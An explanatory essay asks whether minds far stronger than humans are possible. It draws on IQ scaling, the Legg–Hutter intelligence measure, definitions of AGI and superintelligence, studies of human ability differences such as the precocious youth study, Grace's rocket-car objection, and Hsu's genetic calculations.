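# Is human-level intelligence a low bar? What human variation, genetics and neuron speed say about the possibility of far stronger minds

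## What does it mean to say that human intelligence is a low bar?

Human intelligence is a low bar if minds could exist that far outperform any person at nearly every kind of mental work. Many forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that such minds are possible. They treat the human level as one point on a long scale, which a machine might reach and then pass, and they usually call a machine well past that point a superintelligence. The evidence comes from research on how people differ, genetics, the evolution of brains, and the speed of neurons and computers, and from the record of machines that already beat people at particular tasks.

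People who say that AI will surpass us often mean four things at once:

- Minds far stronger than any human mind are physically possible.
- Engineers can build them.
- They would arrive soon after AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI roughly as capable as a typical person across most mental tasks).
- They would have great power in the world.

The main subject here is the claim about possibility. Evidence for it need not support the other three claims, though writers easily move from one to another. *Human-level is not the limit*, an introductory web page on AI safety, moves within a few paragraphs from the limits on the size of a baby's head, to machines the size of a warehouse, to systems that outdo people at military strategy and persuasion. It ends by suggesting that all this could come a short time after AI reaches human level. Each step may be right, but the limits on head size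 bear only on whether bigger brains are possible, not on how persuasive machines could become or how soon.

If engineers built such a mind next year, that would prove such minds possible, but proving them possible would not show whether anyone will build one next year. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a scenario in which engineers never build a stronger mind even though nothing makes one impossible. Some researchers of the time suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress might then stall because nobody could automate the design work it needed, and no machine would ever "wake up".

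How soon AI would far surpass humans after reaching their level also needs its own argument. AISafety.info, the group behind the page on human-level AI, argues in a separate article that investment, hardware and software are all improving exponentially, that AI will increasingly contribute to its own progress, and that machines took only years to go from matching the best chess and Go players to far surpassing them. The group also acknowledges that nobody knows how long the gap after human-level AI would be. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, likewise separate how smart machines can get from how quickly they will get smarter. They point out that if every equal step in ability requires multiplying the computing effort, progress could be slow even while that effort grows exponentially.

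The same DeepMind researchers call a superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they decline to promise that one could cure ageing or restore the climate. A mind could be far better than ours at every mental task and still need a laboratory and permission to use it.

### A short history of the idea

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

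Good was also answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine which stopped at ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. This estimate assumes that human intelligence is a low bar, and Good gave no calculation for the doubling. He also forecast, in a passage Vinge quotes, that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, so his timing was wrong, but that is hardly evidence that such a machine is impossible.

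Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He had "little doubt" that if people could build a machine as intelligent as a human, they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) takes the parts of the argument separately, with sections on hardware, software, the step beyond human-level AI, and whether anyone would want to take that step. The paper outlines a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom wrote that one could also outline a case against this, and that he put the probability by 2033 at less than half. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) covered the whole subject at length. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone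 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. Their conclusion depends heavily on the claim about power, because a reader can accept that far stronger minds are possible and still dispute what one would do, or be able to do, to us.

### Why IQ cannot measure the distance

What IQ would a superintelligence have? The question sounds natural and has no good answer, because of the way psychologists construct the score.

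An IQ test first yields a raw score, such as the number of problems a person solves. The test's makers give it to a large sample of people, rank the results, and rescale the scores to fit a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD measures how spread out the scores are. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the mean, here between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score more than two SDs above it, here over 130. An IQ therefore shows how a person ranks against other people. Someone with an IQ of 130 has outscored roughly 98 people in 100, but this doesn't mean they are 30 percent more intelligent than the average person, just as a runner who finishes tenth isn't half as fast as the one who finishes fifth.

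IQ scores show where a person ranks in the population, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100. The average is 100, and a score of 200 would be 6.67 standard deviations above it. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high. That is roughly nine times the number of people now alive, so no sample could be large enough to confirm such a score.

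The misreading comes from the first IQs, which were quotients, as Legg and Hutter (2007) recount in *Universal Intelligence*. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who performed like a normal ten-year-old would have scored 200, so the number did stand for a doubling, but of age rather than ability. Psychologists have since abandoned mental age, which never suited adults. The spread of scores is also a convention. Legg and Hutter report that a standard deviation of 15 is common in the United States and 25 in Europe, so a performance two standard deviations above the mean would score 130 in the first case and 150 in the second.

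A ranking also hides any change that affects everyone. Test performance rose across the middle half of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but the average IQ stayed at 100 because test makers kept resetting it. Even if everyone became far more capable, the average would return to 100 at the next revision. Legg and Hutter note that ranking works even less well for machines, because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group would change with every advance in technology.

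IQ is still meaningful. Charles Spearman discovered in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. A statistical factor called the general factor, or g, captures this pattern. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 sets of test results from the twentieth century and found positive correlations in every one, with a general component that accounted for around 40 percent of the differences between people, sometimes more. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skill at the particular test, and luck on the day. The g scores from two quite different sets of tests also agree closely, so g doesn't depend much on which tests a psychologist chooses.

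The cause of g is unknown. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes two interpretations. Most psychologists treat g as a sign of a real attribute that drives performance on every test. The other interpretation is that g is a consequence of test performance, a summary with no single thing behind it. The dispute matters for any argument that uses human intelligence to draw conclusions about stronger minds. If one attribute drives all mental abilities, increasing it might improve them all together. If g only summarises many separate processes, someone who wanted a better mind might have to improve them one by one.

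The general factor of intelligence, g, describes how people differ from one another, but machines need not differ from people in the same way. For example, some intelligence tests include mental arithmetic and the recall of digits. A cheap computer does both perfectly, but this doesn't imply that it is good at everything else.

### A scale with no top at the human level

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that does not depend on who else took the test. They collected psychologists' definitions, summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula.

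An agent can be anything that chooses actions: a program, an animal, a person pressing buttons. It takes turns with an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. Chess fits this scheme, with a reward for winning, and so does guessing how two tossed coins will land. Legg and Hutter require that the rewards in any one environment never add up to more than 1. They write V for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and they sum V over the set E of all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simple ones:

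$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

The results for simple agents look sensible. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is only one of infinitely many environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher, because it can exploit some pattern in almost every environment.

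The formula doesn't refer to people, and the human level has no special place on its scale, which continues up to a mathematical maximum, the score of an ideal agent called AIXI that no computer could run. Legg and Hutter do not know where people fall on the scale. They expect humans to do well in very simple environments. They are unsure about complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they even wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as we do.

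So the measure gives "far above human" a meaning but does not give the distance. No procedure can compute K exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used an approximation to build a practical test. No computer can attain the measure's maximum either, so the maximum does not show that any physical machine could get far past us.

The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter defend it with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights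 could move people up or down the scale. Genewein and colleagues mention the option of counting only tasks that interest humans now or will in the future. People would presumably rank much higher on such a scale, because they invented most of the tasks on it.

### AGI and ASI

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the DeepMind report, which uses their measure as loose support for two informal definitions. The report defines AGI as a system that performs at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since current models are already superhuman in many respects, the first AGI would be better than people at many tasks and only about equal to them at others.

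The bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher. Genewein and colleagues require it to exceed large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity, which rules out systems like AlphaGo that are superhuman at only one thing. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, a group about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, spending ten years on a single problem. ASI must reliably outperform such a group in less time, perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Without that limit the comparison would be circular, because people with good enough tools could first build an ASI and then let it solve the problem.

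Bostrom's older definition is easier to satisfy. His 1998 paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the most gifted people in almost every field, including science, wisdom and social skills. Because the comparison is with individuals, a machine could meet this definition and still be less capable than a well-run research institute. The definition also excludes groups such as research institutes, companies and the scientific community. These groups can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

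"Far stronger than human" therefore covers a wide range of abilities. Evidence that a mind could outperform every individual human does not show that it could outperform ten thousand specialists given a decade to work.

### Three forms of superintelligence

A mind could also be ahead of us in more than one way. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises them.

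A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. The simplest example is a human brain copied into software and run on a fast computer. At first it would think exactly as the original did, but it might do a year's thinking in a day. This form of superintelligence is plausible because neurons are slow.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or better organisation. One attempt at this would be to have thousands of copies of the same AI model divide up a large body of research and pool their findings. This form suits work that can be split into parts.

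A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, and can carry out intellectual tasks that they cannot in practice do at all, however long they take. Such tasks are hard for a human writer to name, so Bostrom illustrates the idea with the difference between people and other animals. Vinge had made the same distinction in 1993, between "weak superhumanity", which is human-like thought at high speed, and a "strong" kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

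Which form helps depends on the task. In the reading-group guide's example, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. Bostrom calls the tasks that a form can do itself its direct reach, which differs between forms. He holds that their indirect reach is the same, because any of the three could eventually create the other two. But this is true only of minds that are already good enough to do the research, since no amount of speed would let Vinge's dog design a better mind.

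## How much do people differ in mental ability?

All human brains follow nearly the same design. The physicist Hsu (2014) notes in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that two people's genomes differ at about one position in a thousand, while a person's and a chimpanzee's differ at about one in a hundred. Yet some people never learn to read, and a few create new branches of mathematics. Hsu collects tributes to John von Neumann, who did foundational work in game theory, physics and computer design. Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate in physics, told a former student that von Neumann out-thought Fermi by as much as Fermi out-thought the student.

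According to the argument from variation, if small differences between brains of one design make such a large difference to what people achieve, the best brain so far is unlikely to be the best possible one. The argument needs no theory of how brains work, but it doesn't establish how much better a brain could be, and its strength depends on what causes the differences.

### The best of eight billion

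If a mental ability followed a bell curve exactly, the best person in the world should be roughly 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, the level that only one person in 8 billion would exceed. This corresponds to an IQ of about 195.

If there were a thousand Earths, with 8 trillion people who had the same kinds of genes and schools as we do, the best of them would be near 7.3 SD above the mean. The larger population would give a rare combination more chances to occur, even though brains would be no different.

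The calculation also works for smaller groups. The most able resident of a town of 8,000 would be about 3.7 SD above the mean, and the most able resident of a city of 8 million would be about 5.2 SD above it. Someone who had never left the town might think its most able resident had reached the limit of human ability, and we could be making the same mistake about the cleverest people in history.

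The highest ability anyone has observed depends on how many people have lived, so it may not be the highest possible. The calculation can't prove that ability has no ceiling, because it assumes a bell curve, which has no upper limit. It shows only that we could have met nobody at 7.3 SD even if there were no ceiling.

If human ability had a ceiling, people who would otherwise have gone higher might bunch together just below it, as scores do when a test is too easy. This bunching would be hard to detect in ability itself, because on a bell curve only about 2,300 people alive would be more than 5 SD above the mean, and no test can rank them reliably.

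The example also doesn't show how much an extra SD adds to mental ability. Men's heights have an SD of about 7 centimetres, so the tallest man on the thousand Earths would be only about 7 centimetres taller than the tallest man on ours. If mental ability is similar, the best possible human might be only a little better than the best so far. To find out, psychologists would need to measure the differences in absolute units, as we do for height.

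### Wechsler's small ratios

David Wechsler, an American psychologist who later devised some of the most widely used intelligence tests, tried to measure how much people differ in a 1935 book. He started from the impression that the gap between an Einstein and an average person is almost limitless, and wanted to check it. He gathered about ninety studies of traits ranging from body temperature to memory span, the largest covering nearly 100,000 people. For each trait, he took the 2nd and the 999th person in every thousand and divided the higher measurement by the lower. He left out the highest and lowest in each thousand as likely errors.

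Stephenson (1936), reviewing *The Range of Human Capacities*, listed some of the results:

| Trait | Ratio between the 2nd and 999th person in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

The ratios are small, but they tend to grow as tasks become more complex. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they suppose.

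Stephenson admired the work but doubted that this conclusion would hold for mental abilities, because the ratio depends on the units. On the intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 applicants a year, scores near the two extremes were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. The slowest applicants rarely finished a question in the time allowed, so a longer test with more questions would have widened the gap. Stephenson thought that testing a wide enough range of people could push the ratio into the hundreds.

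The figure for IQ is the least meaningful in the table. On a bell curve, the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand are about 2.9 SD above and below the mean. If the SD is 15, their IQs are about 143 and 57, a ratio of 2.5. With the SD of 25 that Legg and Hutter report for Europe, they would score about 172 and 28, a ratio of about 6. On a very hard exam the ratio has no limit, because the lower score can be zero. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, mentions a year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100.

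Card sorting is a better case because time has a true zero, so someone who sorts a pack in half the time is twice as fast. Wechsler's ratios of two or three are credible for simple mental work like this, but they describe only what people could do when tested. Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* points out that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean present ability, not the most a person could reach.

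Wechsler still had to explain why a few people produce so much more than everyone else. He believed that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, and that this advantage somehow leads to a vast difference in their work.

### How small advantages multiply

William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, proposed a mechanism for differences in researchers' productivity in a 1957 paper on research laboratories. (He later campaigned for eugenics, and *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post, traces those views to the same paper.) According to AI Impacts, Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Zener (1968) extended the analysis and described a typical laboratory in which more than a third of the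 staff published nothing in four years and a small fraction wrote most of the papers.

Shockley's explanation was that a scientist must succeed at several different things to publish a paper. The scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write the result up, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist through the revisions. Failure at any one of these eight steps means no paper, however well the others go. So Shockley multiplied the eight factors together instead of adding them. If one scientist is 50 percent better than another on every factor, the ratio of their outputs is

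$$1.5^8 \approx 25.6$$

If the factors simply added up, the better scientist would produce only 50 percent more.

*Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs* explains that adding up many random influences tends to give a bell curve, while multiplying them tends to give a log-normal distribution, in which the extremes lie much further from the average. Body weight follows the log-normal pattern. The heaviest person ever reliably measured weighed almost eight times the current American average, whereas no adult is eight times the average height.

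Wechsler's small ratios are therefore compatible with Shockley's large ones, because people may differ only modestly on each component of mental work and still differ greatly in how much they complete.

This model helps the case for stronger minds because they would not need any new kind of ability. If the eight factors were independent, only about one person in 1.7 million would be in the top sixth on all eight, although millions of people reach that level on any one of them. The factors are surely correlated in practice, which makes such people more common, but a mind that combined ordinary human strengths more reliably than people do could still outproduce nearly everyone. But under the same model, a machine that did seven of the steps superbly and could not do the eighth would publish nothing.

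A 25-fold gap in output does not imply a 25-fold gap in intelligence, though. Several of Shockley's factors, such as the persistence to revise a paper, depend partly on temperament. The way a field distributes rewards can also widen the gap. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability is not, for instance if everyone cites whichever paper already has the most citations. A book can sell any number of copies without further work by its author. *How much does performance differ between people*, a review of such data, found that the top 1 percent account for between 4 percent and over 80 percent of the total, depending on the field, which is too wide a range for ability alone to explain.

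### The precocious youth study

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring ability in childhood and then recording what the children go on to achieve. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has done this since 1971. Julian Stanley founded it at Johns Hopkins University as a planned fifty-year project. Its five cohorts total more than 6,000 people (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001), and the next survey of the participants from the 1970s is due to begin in January 2027 (Benbow and Lubinski, *Study Updates*, 2026).

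The design solves the problem of tests that are too easy. The organisers found most participants at about age 12 or 13, through scores in the top few percent on ordinary school tests. Such tests cannot separate a very able child from an extraordinary one, since both get nearly everything right. So the organisers gave the children the SAT, a US college entrance exam that students normally take at 17 or 18. The children's scores on this much harder test spread out about as widely as those of final-year high school students. If the researchers had waited until the participants were 17, nearly all of them would have scored near the top.

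*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that more than a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1 percent of people. The bell curve gives a similar figure. The top 1 percent begins about 2.3 SD above the mean, and the highest of 8 billion people should be near 6.3 SD, so the top 1 percent covers about 4 of the nearly 13 SD between the lowest person and the highest.

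Even within the top 1 percent, higher scores went with greater achievement. The researchers divided more than 2,300 participants from this group into quarters by their SAT scores before or around age 13, then compared their achievements more than 25 years later. In one comparison, 13.2 percent of the top quarter held a patent, against 4.8 percent of the bottom quarter and about 1 percent of the general population. In the top quarter, 10.5 percent had incomes in the top 5 percent of the country, against 4.8 percent in the bottom quarter. The top quarter was also more likely to have earned a doctorate or published research. According to Lubinski and Benbow, similar differences remained when researchers compared people with the same level of education from universities of similar standing, so entry to better universities does not explain all of the gap.

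The highest scorers did better still. Lubinski and Benbow describe two groups who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning, 320 people from this study and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University. Forty-four percent of the first group and 37 percent of the Duke group earned doctorates, compared with fewer than 2 percent of Americans. Fifteen percent of the first group and 9 percent of the Duke group held patents.

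In an earlier study, *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people whose scores on an exam before age 13 had put them in the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 graduate students at the highest-ranked American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. Universities had chosen the graduate students after years of evidence about their work, yet by their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful.

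Tenure rates are less impressive. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, followed two of the study's broader cohorts for four decades and found that 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university. The rates among the top 1 in 10,000 were not much higher, at 7.5 percent in this study and 4.3 percent in Duke's. The comparison is rough, because the broader cohorts were older and had more time to win tenure. Still, most people with extremely high scores don't become professors or inventors, and we shouldn't expect a test score to identify the next von Neumann.

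The study also can't isolate ability as the cause. Children who did well on a hard exam at 12 may also have had more encouragement, better schools or a stronger interest in mathematics. Lubinski and Benbow stress how much the participants differed in the hours they were willing to work. They suggest that exceptional performers have more of each known quality rather than a unique one, which is very close to Shockley's account.

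Very able people can also be much stronger in one ability than another. Some of those in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics were only around the top 1 percent for verbal reasoning. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, a review of the team's findings, concludes that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and that their relative strengths predict the field. In a group of 563 participants, mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation in what kind of creative work people had produced by age 48, and spatial scores added another 7.5 percentage points. A mind that matched the best people in all three abilities would already be very rare, even if it did not surpass them in any one.

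### Do the returns to ability flatten at the top?

Many people believe that intelligence stops mattering beyond some point. *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, an article that rejects the idea, reports that this point is usually put at an IQ of 120. If intelligence did stop mattering there, the argument from variation would be much less interesting, because brains could exceed the human maximum without achieving anything more.

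The precocious youth study is evidence against a threshold at 120, since everyone in the top 1 percent is well above it. But the same team ran the study and wrote most of the papers about it, so independent evidence is valuable. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) analysed four large surveys that tested 48,558 young people in the United States and Britain and followed them into later life. Higher ability went with better results in most areas of education, work and health. The researchers also checked whether results levelled off or worsened as ability rose, and found almost no such effects that were large enough to matter or consistent across the surveys.

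Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on a compulsory military test with their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about 1 standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

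The two findings can both be true. Brown and colleagues looked at how well people of a given ability did, while Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how able people of a given income were. Suppose that pay depends on both ability and luck, and that luck occasionally makes an enormous difference. Extra ability would then raise a person's expected pay at every level, but most of the very highest earners would be people who had been extremely lucky, so average ability would stop rising with income at the top. The Swedish plateau is therefore good evidence that enormous pay is a poor sign of enormous ability, but weak evidence that more ability stops helping.

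Other occupations may select for ability more strictly. Hsu describes a 1952 study in which the psychologist Anne Roe gave a difficult test to 64 eminent scientists, including the chemist Linus Pauling. Their median scores were around 4 SD above the mean in both mathematical and verbal ability. Like the Swedish team, Roe started with successful people and looked at their ability, but she found a far higher level. The sample was small, and scores this extreme are imprecise. Hsu takes this to mean that high ability is necessary but not sufficient for success in science, and that more of it continues to help "well into the far tail".

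There is less evidence about higher levels of ability. In a survey of 48,558 ordinary people, a bell curve would put only about 65 more than 3 SD above the mean, so Brown and colleagues could not have detected a plateau that began there. The precocious youth data extend to roughly 4 SD, and nobody has useful numbers beyond that. Some of the outcomes also depend on being better than other people. Universities have a limited number of tenured posts, for example, and there would be no more of them if everyone became more able. Patents and discoveries are better evidence, because one person's discovery need not prevent another's.

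### Grace's rocket cars

The most serious challenge to the argument from variation concerns where the variation comes from. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) disputes the claim that AI would pass through the human range quickly. Some people reason that because the brains of the least and most intelligent humans are almost identical, the human range must be a narrow band on the scale of possible minds. An AI that reached the bottom of the band would then need only slight improvements to reach the top, and would become superhuman almost before anyone noticed that it was nearly human.

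Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that the smartest humans could be better copies of the same design, rather than having a better design. Imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds, from several hundred miles an hour down to a crawl. You are building your own car, which is not quite as fast as the slowest in the yard. Because the rocket cars are so similar, you expect that once yours reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the fastest of them.

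The expectation is wrong because the slow rocket cars are broken. One might have a faulty fuel tank that a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. It already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. Your home-made car contains none of that work, so getting it from two miles an hour to several hundred could take two centuries of engineering. Similarly, a person with a severe cognitive impairment has almost everything a brilliant brain requires, while an AI that performs at the same level may have very little of it.

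Grace then pushed the original reasoning to an absurd conclusion. A dead person's brain can look very like a living one, and machines passed the level of a dead human long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that they would soon overtake the living. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which is the one thing that matters. Grace agreed that the difference is important and said this was the point, because brains can look alike and still differ in whatever makes them work.

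Human ability could vary widely even if brains are very hard to improve. Each generation introduces new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. If many of them affect the brain, the spread of intelligence depends mainly on the balance between these two processes, not on how hard it is to design a better brain. AI Impacts makes the same point with a simpler machine. Breaking a random part will often make the machine worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a random part would make it better.

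The objection succeeds against the claim that Grace was attacking. Human variation gives no reason to think that improving on the human design is easy, or that AI will cross the human range quickly. (How long machines have actually taken to cross it in particular tasks is a separate matter, which needs its own evidence.)

It does not show that the best human is the best possible mind. A reader made this distinction in a comment under the article, suggesting that a similar argument shows that greatly superhuman intelligence is physically possible but implies nothing about how suddenly it would arrive. Grace agreed that AI far beyond human abilities was likely, but did not see how the similarity of human brains supported this.

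Part of the reader's argument still holds. If people differ because their brains carry different amounts of damage, then a brain with less damage than anyone has yet had would outperform the best so far. Even the best brains so far may carry some damage. But removing damage can only bring a brain up to the limit of its design, just as repairs can only bring a car up to the speed its design allows. Going beyond that limit takes a better design, and differences caused by damage don't show whether one exists.

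The gap between the cleverest people and someone with no genetic faults affecting the brain depends on how many faults people carry and how much harm each one does. If most people carried two or three serious faults, the cleverest might carry none and already be at the limit of the design. If everyone carried thousands of tiny ones, even von Neumann would have had most of them, and removing them could in principle make human brains much better without changing the design. Geneticists have found evidence that every genome contains many slightly harmful variants, which makes the second case more plausible.

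## How far could existing gene variants raise intelligence?

Hsu argued in 2014 that the right combination of gene variants already present in the human population could produce someone far more intelligent than anyone who has lived. (A variant is one of the alternative versions of the DNA at a given place in the genome.) He thought this person would be as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, a popular version of the argument published in Nautilus, he put the person's IQ at around 1,000, though he doubted that a score so far outside the existing human range would mean anything.

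The argument requires that genes cause much of the difference in intelligence between people, that they do so through thousands of variants with tiny effects, and that those effects add up. Geneticists have fairly good evidence for all three claims among ordinary people. The main dispute is whether the effects would still add up in a genome unlike anyone's.

### Heritability in twins and in DNA

Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences within a particular population. A heritability of 0.5 for intelligence would mean that the variance (the square of the standard deviation) would fall by half if everyone had the same genes, not that half of anyone's intelligence came from genes.

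Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In *Thinking positively* (2015), Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues used the tests that the Swedish military gave to 3 million 18-year-old men between 1968 and 2010. The scores of 3,039 pairs of identical twins correlated at 0.80, and those of 3,196 pairs of fraternal twins at 0.51. Both kinds of twins grow up together, so the researchers attributed the greater similarity of identical twins to their genes. Since fraternal twins share half of the variable genes, the gap of 0.29 reflects only the other half, and doubling it gives a heritability of 0.58.

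Adoption studies also suggest that genes strongly influence IQ. In the data that Hsu collected, the IQs of 87 pairs of identical twins raised in different families correlated at 0.77, while those of unrelated children raised in the same family correlated at only 0.05. However, adoptive homes tend to be stable and well off, so similar surroundings may explain part of the resemblance between separated twins.

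Heritability can change with living conditions. Hsu notes that estimates can be much lower when some of the people studied grew up with poverty, malnutrition or little schooling. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites studies with the opposite pattern, in which genes accounted for less of the variation in schooling and IQ among better-off people, perhaps because good schools help children who would otherwise fall behind.

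Heritability within a population also does not explain differences between populations. Height is one of the most heritable human traits, yet average height in European countries rose by almost 2 SD in about a century as diet and hygiene improved. Genes cannot have changed much in so few generations. Two groups can therefore differ by nearly 2 SD because of their environments, even if genes explain most of the differences within each group. Hsu warns against concluding from the heritability of intelligence that differences in average scores between groups are genetic.

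Geneticists can also estimate heritability without twins, by testing whether unrelated people with more similar DNA also have more similar scores. These estimates are lower than those from twin studies. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (Wolfram, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that common variants account for about 22 percent of the variance on the reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British database of genes and health.

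Part of the gap between 22 percent and the Swedish 58 percent comes from the test, which has only 13 questions. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at about 0.61. Wolfram and colleagues calculate that with a perfectly reliable test, the 22 percent figure might rise above 35 percent. Recent whole-genome analyses, which also include rarer variants, give estimates of about 33 to 40 percent. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the gap. Very rare variants may contribute, and twin studies may overestimate heritability.

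### Adding up ten thousand variants

Hsu's calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence. At each place a person has either a helpful version or a harmful one, with an even chance of each, and every place matters equally. Counting a person's helpful versions is then like counting heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average person has 5,000. For N tosses with a chance p of heads, the standard deviation of the count is

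$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)} = \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 50$$

One SD is 50 helpful versions, so someone with 5,050 is 1 SD above the mean of 5,000, and someone with 5,300 is 6 SD above it, where Hsu places von Neumann. A genome with all 10,000 would be 100 SD above the mean.

The result is so large because the helpful and harmful versions nearly cancel out in everyone. Almost all people have between 4,800 and 5,200 helpful versions out of a possible 10,000. With only 100 variants, the best genome would be just 10 SD above the mean. Chance would never produce the ideal genome in either case, and with 10,000 variants the odds against it are a number with more than 3,000 digits.

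Hsu's figure of 10,000 is rough. He compared the DNA of several thousand people, pair by pair, to see how many extra genetic differences went with a difference of 1 SD in ability. He found about 40, which implies roughly 10,000 variants if the harmful versions are fairly rare. But random fluctuations in the data were larger than this signal. Hsu inferred that the true number could not be much higher than 10,000, because a stronger signal would have stood out. It must be in the thousands, because if only a few variants were responsible, each would have a large effect and geneticists would have found them easily.

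An even chance of each version is probably wrong too. Natural selection makes harmful versions rarer, so Hsu also considered a model in which only 10 percent of people have the harmful version at each place. The average person then carries 1,000 harmful versions, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 30$$

Removing all 1,000 gives a gain of 1,000 divided by 30, or about 33 SD. (Both calculations count one copy of each place in the genome. People have two, one from each parent, and counting both would raise the results by about 40 percent.)

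All of the gain in this second model comes from removing faults, like repairs to Grace's rocket cars. If the model is right, no one has yet come close to the limit of the human design.

Some of Hsu's data support the model. Pairs of people who were both below average in height or ability tended to have more genetic differences than pairs who were both above average. We should expect this if rare gene variants do harm. Two people with 1,100 harmful variants each will mostly have different ones, so their genomes will differ more than those of two people with 900 each.

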